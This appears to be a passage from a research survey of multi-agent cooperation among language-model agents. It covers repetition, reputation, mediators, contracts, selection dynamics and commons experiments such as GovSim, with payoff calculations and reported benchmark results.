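The oldest way to sustain cooperation is to have the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are *T* = 5 for exploiting a cooperator, *R* = 3 for mutual cooperation, *P* = 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. After every round, the game continues with probability δ. Both agents follow grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

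An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, a total of

*T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if *R* / (1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ *T* − δ(*T* − *P*), and therefore

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

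The game lasts 1 / (1 − δ) rounds on average, so at the threshold the agents expect two rounds. If δ is 0.8, they expect five, and cooperating earns an average of 15 points, compared with 5 + 4 = 9 for defecting. A bigger temptation or a delay before the partner can respond raises the threshold.

Cooperation lasts only if the agents don't know which round is final. If they know, both defect in that round because cooperating can't affect later play. Cooperating in the round before then can't influence the final round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) points out that the models in Affonso's benchmark did abandon cooperation in the last round of finite games.

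Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both agents always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts.

### Reputation

Agents in a large market may never meet the same partner twice. An agent that cheats one partner can still suffer for it if later partners know its record. Researchers often study this with the donor game, in which one agent, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another a benefit *b*. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, describe a simple rule for it. An agent's score rises when it gives and falls when it refuses, and donors help only those with a good score. If a donor knows the recipient's score with probability *q*, free-riding does not pay as long as

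*qb* > *c*.

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, donors must know the score more than half the time.

Under this rule, a donor that refuses to help a free-rider damages its own score, so it would do better to help everyone and let others do the punishing. Game theorists call these indiscriminate helpers second-order free-riders, and free-riders can return in a population made up of them. A better rule leaves a donor's reputation intact when it refuses to help an agent with a bad reputation. To apply it, agents must process much more information, because they need to know whom their partner refused and what the refused agent had done earlier.

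### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. Everyone can read the mediator's rule in advance. Suppose the rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. In the same prisoner's dilemma, A's payoffs are as follows:

| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
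|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator never leaves A worse off than either of its other two options, and it leaves A better off than both if B also delegates. The mediator removes the risk of cooperating with a defector.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both agents agree that whoever cooperates collects 3 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. If only A cooperates, its payoff rises from 0 to 3, while B's falls from 5 to 2.

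| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now earns more by cooperating whatever B does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any transfer *M* above 2 has this effect, because *M* must exceed *T* − *R* = 2 to remove the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and 1 to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile. The contract only moves points between the players, so the total in each cell stays the same.

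Mediators, contracts and repeated interaction have different practical requirements. Agents must be able to trust a mediator to follow its published rule. A contract requires someone to observe what each agent did and enforce the payment, and the agents need something transferable to pay with. Repeated interaction needs no outside authority, but the agents must keep dealing with each other over time.

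### Comparing the mechanisms

Earlier experiments tested one mechanism at a time, usually in one or two games. *CoopEval* compares all four with the same models and games. It first proves that if every agent prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, agents can reach that outcome's payoffs under mediation or contracts, and also under repetition or a full reputation system if δ is high enough. They can do so in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. For repetition with limited memory, and for a reputation system that shows only a partner's own record, the proof covers only the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

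The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will find them. To test whether they do, Tewolde and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The six played in every combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels.

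The five games included a stag hunt and four social dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
- a public goods game for three agents, with a multiplier of 1.5;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two agents each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price takes 2 points more than that price while the other gets 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other slightly;
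- a trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides whether to share the returns.

For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. The threshold formula gives 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 for the traveller's dilemma, and 0.625 for the agent that holds the money in the trust game, so 0.8 was enough in all of them. One version of reputation showed agents only their partner's recent games, while the other also showed the histories of the partner's former partners and of those agents' partners. For mediation and contracts, every agent wrote a proposal, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

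The table gives scaled payoffs, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
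| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the highest average, but mostly because of the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma they did no better than mediation, and in the trust game repetition did better than both. Repetition did badly in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

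With mediation and contracts, one good proposal could serve the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection for each agent, whatever the other agents did. Once a contract had won the vote, agents nearly always accepted it, and it was then easy to decide whether to cooperate. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest.

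A high average score can hide unequal results. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when all defect, though this figure varied greatly between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and an agent that accepts poor terms can end up worse off than it would be with no mechanism.

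The averages exclude the stag hunt, where the ranking of mechanisms is almost reversed. Out of a possible 5 points, agents earned 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two forms of reputation. The top four scores are close, but contracts clearly helped least in this game, where agents need reassurance about their partner and have no temptation to exploit it. GPT-4o and Qwen did especially poorly with contracts, perhaps because writing and reading them made a simple game more complicated.

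### Why reputation did badly

Under the reputation mechanism, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other agents in 58 per cent of their written explanations, far more than under any other mechanism. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. An agent therefore gained little by building a good reputation.

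Giving agents more information reduced cooperation, although the theory of second-order free-riders suggests that they need that information. Shortening the visible history improved cooperation, as did lowering δ, which should have weakened the incentive to protect a reputation. These results suggest that the models cooperated less because they had trouble interpreting the records, not because they worked out that defection was to their advantage.

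In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the project, Tewolde cautions that *CoopEval* compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Mediation and contracts may have succeeded because of the proposing and voting procedure. The reputation systems showed agents raw histories without a shared standard for judging them, and a different design could have ranked higher.

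Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built such a design in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with selfish and some with prosocial personalities, played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner and a score from −1 to 1. It could pass the judgement on as gossip, and it decided whether to keep the partner as a contact for future games. The figures below are average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

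| Condition | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 |
| Without written reputations | 0.46 |
| Without either | 0.09 |

Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut off the defectors. Two other scenarios, about saving energy and sharing the returns on an investment, gave similar results. Gossip added little, possibly because about 90 per cent of it was positive and so gave agents few warnings.

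Two differences from *CoopEval* could explain the success. The agents here reduced each history to a judgment and updated it, so they never had to interpret a long record during a game. They could also avoid defectors, whereas *CoopEval* assigned partners at random. Agents in all four conditions had a network of contacts, so choosing partners was not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. But no condition combined written reputations with random partners, so the experiment cannot show whether reputation would have worked if agents had been unable to avoid defectors.

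### What selection does to a population

Users tend to copy agents that earn more and drop those that earn less. Replicator dynamics is a standard model of this process. If a share *xᵢ* of the population uses model *i*, and that model earns *fᵢ* on average against the current population, then in the version Tewolde and colleagues used,

new *xᵢ* = *xᵢ* exp(η*fᵢ*) / Σ *xⱼ* exp(η*fⱼ*),

where η sets the speed of change and the sum runs over all models. The formula has the same form as the learning rule of Barfuss and colleagues, with shares of a population in place of the probabilities of actions.

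Suppose half of a population always cooperates and half always defects in the single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3. With η = 0.1, the cooperators' share falls to 46 per cent after one step and eventually to zero. Under the contract with a transfer of 3, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 1.5, so the cooperators' share rises to 54 per cent and keeps growing.

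Under repetition, the outcome depends on the starting shares. Let δ be 0.8, and let a share *x* of the population play grim trigger while the rest always defect. Two grim-trigger agents earn 15 each. When a grim-trigger agent meets a defector, it earns 4 and the defector earns 9. Two defectors earn 5 each. Grim trigger therefore does better when

15*x* + 4(1 − *x*) > 9*x* + 5(1 − *x*),

which means *x* > 1/7. Reciprocity can spread from a small minority, but not from a single agent in a large population.

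Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of their six models and ran 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average before selection | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. When a mechanism was in place, selection removed the models that failed to cooperate, and the wide gaps between repetition, mediation and contracts almost disappeared. The models' ranking also changed. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best earner to second-worst, so its early success had depended on which other models were present. The researchers could not apply the method to reputation, because an agent's results there depend on a changing series of partners rather than on a fixed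 payoff for each pair of models.

The scores near 1 show that the models that earned the most also cooperated well with one another, but not that a mixed population would, because selection had removed much of the mixture. Selection could only change the proportions of six existing models, so it never introduced a new agent designed to exploit the others, which is the threat a real market would eventually face.

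Vallinder and Hughes had earlier let strategies change from one generation to the next. Twelve agents played a donor game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up, and no pair met twice. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read their strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. Donations grew among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders. Donations improved little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and GPT-4o agents became more distrustful. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the starting strategies.

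Selection may not have caused these changes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that new agents might drift towards generosity or caution because of how the model rewrites strategies, regardless of which agents survive. A control group without selection would separate the two explanations, but the 2024 experiment had none.

### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

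Two agents that run on the same model may make the same choice without any communication. If A expects B to decide as it does, then mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the likely outcomes, and cooperation pays more. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, express this with a number *b*, the probability that B would make the same switch as A. Suppose both plan to cooperate and A considers defecting. It expects *P* if B switches too and *T* if B does not, so it should keep cooperating if

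*bP* + (1 − *b*)*T* ≤ *R*, which means *b* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

This is the patience threshold with *b* in place of δ, and for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is again 0.5. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is sound. Evidential decision theory counts a choice as better if it is evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Since A's choice does not cause B's, causal decision theory recommends defection no matter how similar the agents are.

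Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often arguing that its choice could not affect its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Similarity increased cooperation much less in a public goods game with more than two agents.

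The weakness of this mechanism is that most models relied on any score they received. In some tests, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such a score as noise, and even these two sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 per cent. Anyone who can supply a false score could therefore get an agent to cooperate with a defector.

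Models also overestimated their similarity to others. When the researchers calculated similarity from how often two models gave the same answers on a difficult exam, the models almost always defected and achieved only 2 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. When the models judged similarity themselves, from each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they achieved 62 per cent. This cooperation depended on an overestimate that a more careful model might not make.

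Kundu and colleagues rank the best versions of their similarity method level with contracts and just above mediation, but they compare their own results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their best version achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain, mediation 83 per cent and contracts 84 per cent, so similarity would more fairly rank below both.

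### Differences between laboratories

Whether cooperation survives also depends on who built the agents. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models from four Chinese laboratories to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language. One outside model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turned them all into code, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison.

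The strategies then competed in a Moran process, a simulation that began with 12 agents, four of each attitude. At each step, one agent was copied and the copy replaced another agent, with higher-payoff agents more likely to be copied. This repeated until only one attitude remained. Over 500 runs with the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 8 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If payoffs made no difference, the figure would be 33 per cent. In a similar study, four Western models ranged from 2 to 14 per cent. The Chinese and Western models both averaged 5 per cent, so a model's country of origin was a poor predictor of how its strategies would fare.

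A model can have a low figure because its aggressive strategies are crude, rather than because it is cooperative. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies lost because they never cooperated with anyone and so earned about 1 point per round, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 from one another. DeepSeek's aggressive strategies cooperated some of the time and earned about 2 points per round against cooperators, which made them harder to displace.

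Errors harmed cooperation more than the choice of laboratory did. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite, aggressive strategies took over in 28 to 44 per cent of runs with the standard prompt, and Qwen3-Max went from the lowest rate without errors to the highest with them. Errors can undermine reciprocal strategies because an accidental defection can set off retaliation that neither side intended. Each of these populations contained strategies from only one laboratory, so the results do not show how a Kimi agent would fare against a GLM agent in an open market.

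## How a shared resource is preserved or exhausted

The games in the previous section give the same payoffs in every round. A fishery or a pasture changes with use, because it regrows from whatever the agents leave behind. The agents start with a full pool and decide how much to take, whereas in a public goods game they build up the pool by giving. An agent that takes too much reduces what every agent, including itself, can take later.

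### A lake that doubles every month

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known experiment of this kind for language-model agents, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, and the software carries out all five choices at once and publishes them. The agents then talk freely. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts up to 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass for sheep or clean river water for factories.

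The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no lower than this month's. If *h*(*t*) is the stock in month *t*, then

*f*(*t*) = the largest *x* for which min(100, 2 × (*h*(*t*) − *x*)) ≥ *h*(*t*).

The fish double each month, so the agents can catch up to half the stock without depleting it. When the lake is full, at 100 tons, five agents can take 10 tons each. The remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so the agents can repeat this catch indefinitely. If they take 12 tons each every month, the lake is empty in the third month.

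| Month | Stock | Tons wanted | Tons caught | Left | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

When each agent takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls by 20 tons and then by 40, because the loss caused by a constant excess doubles each month. Even 11 tons each would empty the lake in the fourth month. Agents that take 12 tons end up with an average of 32 tons each, compared with 120 for agents that take 10 tons a month all year.

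A single greedy agent can still gain, but only if the others then catch less so that the stock recovers. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The stock then recovers only to 80, and the group must limit its next catch to 30 tons, or 6 each, to restore it to 100. Over the two months the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20, and the others get 16. If they all try to take 20 in the second month, they empty the lake, and the greedy agent finishes with about 36 tons instead of the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 a month for a year.

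Selfish agents may have good reason to preserve a shared resource, provided they care enough about later months. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents that each pursued their own interest would have sustained a shared reserve under the standard settings, and would have drained it only if they had valued the future less. Language-model agents that drain such a reserve are therefore making a mistake even by selfish standards.

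### Measuring survival, efficiency, equality and over-use

Survival time is the number of months before collapse, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. A group could survive by hardly fishing, so Piatti and colleagues also measure efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − max(0, 12 × 50 − total catch) / (12 × 50).

A group that takes 50 tons every month scores 100 per cent. One that empties the lake in the first month scores 16.7 per cent, and the group in the table above scores 26.7 per cent. If *Rᵢ* is agent *i*'s total catch and *N* the number of agents, then

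equality = 1 − Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (2*N* × Σ*ᵢ* *Rᵢ*).

This is 1 when all catches are equal, and 0.2 when one of five agents takes everything.

Over-use is the share of individual catches that are too large. The original formula compares each agent's catch with *f*(*t*), the threshold for the whole group. By that formula, the agents that took 12 tons each would have no over-use, although they emptied the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares each catch with *f*(*t*)/*N*, an equal share of that threshold. This makes more sense, but figures from the two formulas are not comparable.

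### Talk, newcomers and "what if everyone did this?"

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024, running each five times in each of the three settings. GPT-4o did best, surviving the year in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 per cent), followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7 per cent) and GPT-4 Turbo (40 per cent). Most of the others did not survive the year in any run, and many emptied the resource in the first month.

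Over-use rose by 22 per cent when the researchers stopped four of the better models from talking to each other. Elsewhere, the paper reports that communication reduced over-use by 21 per cent. More than half of the messages were negotiation, usually about a limit on catches. The agents needed that limit because no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30 per cent of the time when asked to decide alone.

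A further experiment tested whether a cooperative group could absorb a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to develop a habit of restraint before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 8 runs in 15 to 5, which could be chance, but equality also fell, from 94.4 to 71.7 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer began with a large catch and reduced it after the others objected.

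Universalization is the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The researchers prompted it by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. *Kant-Q* (2026) builds a similar idea into a learning rule, based on an equilibrium in which no agent would want everyone to change their behaviour in the same way. Its agents, simple learners rather than language models, settled on exactly 10 tons each in the GovSim fishery.

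The added sentence contains the sustainable amount as well as the moral question, so the benefit might come from the number alone. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which ran the fishery three times for each model, offers evidence for this. Without the sentence, GPT-4o survived every run and never over-fished, but it caught only 71.3 tons per agent. With the sentence, it caught 115.9 tons. A moral appeal to restraint is unlikely to make agents fish more, but an agent that learns the limit can safely fish up to it. Giving agents the number without mentioning "everyone" would test this directly.

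GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 also survived all 12 months in the reproduction. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but survived the full year with the added sentence. GPT-4o-mini could also learn from better partners if there were enough of them. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents over-fished at first and then cut back after the discussion, and the group survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived one run in three. With three, the lake collapsed in the first month, before the agents could talk.

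Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fish with household rubbish that agents had to clear away, a task they describe as mathematically equivalent. Nearly all the models then succeeded, including several that had failed in the fishery, and some groups proposed taking turns. The models' behavior evidently depended on how the scenario was described as well as on the numbers.

### How newer models score

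Studies from 2026 use newer models but also change GovSim's rules, so their scores do not show how much models have improved on the original test.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) stays fairly close to the original. Five agents share the same lake and can talk, but each needs 7 tons of fish a month. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and drops out permanently when they run out. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. The fishery lasted 12 months with at least one agent left in 72.5 per cent of all runs, including the 52.5 per cent in which no agent starved.

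In Borah's version, four agents share a pool of $120 and cannot exchange messages. GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 preserved the pool in all five of their runs, while o4-mini did so in two. But agents give up much less by holding back here than in GovSim. Each agent earns a third of every dollar it takes, plus a quarter of every dollar left in the pool. Leaving a dollar therefore reduces the agent's immediate earnings by only 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of a dollar, whereas a GovSim agent gives up the whole value of each fish it leaves.

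In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's payoffs but removed the discussion. Five agents running on a Qwen3.5 model lasted an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 months, or just over three months. Asking each agent to predict the others before acting raised this only to 32.2 per cent. An agent that predicts that the others will fish heavily has a reason to fish first, which makes the prediction come true.

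A third prompt, under which agents worked out how to divide the resource from the situation they could all see, raised survival to 85.2 per cent. The prompt explains that what one agent takes from a contested resource is lost to the others, and tells the agents to divide it into shares. Like the universalization sentence, it supplies part of the solution. The result shows that the model could follow a sustainable plan once it had one, but doesn't show that it would have found one unaided.

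### When one agent has more power

Borah also gave one agent more power than the rest. A "boss" chose its catch after seeing what the other three had taken, but had the same catch limit. A "king" also moved last, but could take everything that was left. Across eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss and 72.7 per cent lower with a king than in groups of equals. GPT-5 survived every run among equals but none with a king. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash still survived every run. In one run Borah describes, GPT-4o's king took little until the final round.

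Poor arithmetic does not explain these collapses. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, yet its groups lasted one round under a king, an agent with unlimited access to the resource. Piatti and colleagues had found that models with better scores on such tests preserved the resource for longer. That makes sense among equals, where every agent's judgement matters, but a king can empty the pool however well the others reason.

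### Elected leaders

A leader who relies on persuasion can also help a group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. In groups of 8 or 20, four candidates with different attitudes to other agents' welfare each proposed a policy, and the remaining agents voted. The winner's policy guided the next harvest, but every agent still chose its own catch in private. The leader, who alone could see the true figures, then reported on the harvest and opened the discussion. The fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, and each run lasted up to six cycles.

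Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 per cent longer. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
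| Permanent leader, favours the group | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent leader, self-sacrificing | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Permanent leader, favours itself | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Permanent leader, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A good permanent leader did better here than an elected one. Elections helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since voters mostly chose cooperative candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes. A designer who already knows which agent is cooperative has less need for an election.

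The comparison with leaderless groups is flawed because those groups contained only neutral agents, whereas half of each eight-agent group with elections consisted of candidates, who also fished. Some of the gain may therefore come from having cooperative members. A fairer control would keep the same mix of personalities but have no leader.

### Rules that agents write themselves

In Rehm's experiment, agents could make binding laws, whereas the leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' study could not force anyone to follow a policy. An agent proposed a law as a short computer program, which could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tested the program and showed its immediate effects. If a majority then voted for the law, it applied in later rounds. Unlike the contracts in the previous section, a law could bind an agent that had voted against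 it.

Rehm tried this with a lake of constant size and with two that shrank, running each condition 40 times. The last two columns give the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

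Laws seem to have helped when there was enough for everyone, but the evidence is modest. The *p*-value was 0.035 before correcting for six comparisons and 0.211 after. When the lake shrank, laws made almost no difference.

Across the three lakes, 16.9 per cent of all proposed laws would have expelled a named member, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed. In the harshest case, a full lake yields 28 tons, exactly enough for four agents. There, 91 of the 118 expulsion proposals would have removed at least two members at once, more than needed to reduce the group to four.

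To find out why such laws failed, Rehm took one law from a run and asked agents to vote on altered versions. When the preview named the agent that would be expelled, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote on the delayed version, so they had not overlooked it.

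Adding a single sentence had an even larger effect on whether agents would accept their own expulsion under the harshest conditions. Without an added sentence, they voted for it 34 per cent of the time. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and an instruction to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Because the votes changed so much with the wording, they are poor evidence of any stable attitude to self-sacrifice.

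Two changes helped in the harshest case. Extended reasoning raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, although it had made several models less cooperative in the earlier single-round games. All eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning expelled members. A starting treasury of 100 tons also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, but ten of the eleven groups that succeeded this way kept all five agents. At the final capacity the group falls 7 tons short each month, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 months if the agents passed a law to share it out. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival to 15 per cent, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

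### Recovery after a crash

Under GovSim's rules, a damaged resource is also hard to restore, because most agents have to hold back at the same time. Suppose over-fishing has reduced the stock to 40 tons. If everyone stops fishing, it grows to 80 in one month and 100 in two. If one agent keeps taking 12 tons a month, the stock still recovers, to 56, 88 and then 100. If two agents each take 12 tons a month, it falls to 32 and then 16, and the next harvest empties the lake.

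*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), an article from the MIT Media Lab, reports an experiment using Fishbanks, a business-school game about competing fishing companies. Six agents tried to maximise their catches over 35 rounds. One group shared their decisions and reasons. The other group also shared "sensitivities", statements of how their decisions would change if conditions changed. For example, a company might say it would keep its fleet small if the others did too. Software combined these statements and passed the result to each agent before its next decision.

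Both groups quickly reduced the fish from about 2,500 to below 200. The first group's stock never recovered and ended at 29. Its agents cut back at different times, so one agent's restraint left more fish for another. In the second group, the agents fished less at about the same time, and the stock rebuilt. It later declined and recovered again, ending at 701. The second group also caught more fish in total, 4,480 compared with 3,454, and earned $44,100 compared with $25,324.

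The stock recovered only partially, to 701, which is 28 per cent of its starting level, and Chopra does not state how many runs the figures represent. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of the same method, which ran Fishbanks with 12 agents for eight seasons and five trials. Sharing sensitivities kept the stock above a critical level for two more seasons but did not prevent its collapse. Eight seasons may have been too few for a recovery to appear.

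Chopra attributes the difference to better interaction between agents that were no more intelligent than before, but a shared quota might explain it more simply. In the earlier paper, Chopra and colleagues list "sustainable quotas" as the quantity that the software updates in Fishbanks. If the later experiment did the same, agents in the second group had a common number to aim at, as GovSim's agents did when given the added sentence. A third group with a quota but no sensitivities would show how much the sensitivities contributed.

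### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In the collective-risk dilemma, agents have to give up enough of their own money to prevent a disaster. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. Each agent paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool every round for ten rounds. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with probability *p*.

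An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each agent keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each expects to keep 40 × (1 − *p*). Paying is better for the group when

20 > 40 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2.

Agents that respond to the stakes should contribute little when the risk is low. When people played under these rules, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 per cent and none did at 10 per cent. Huynh and colleagues ran 110 games per model, each with six copies of that model, at risks from 0 to 100 per cent.

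| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect, as at high risk. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but roughly an equal share at every other risk level. Several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk but still contributed the same amount. Telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its share at high risk.

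The success rate does not show how much a group contributed beyond the target or how far short it fell. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok kept contributing long after the pool was full. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then stopped, which left its groups about 12 units short.

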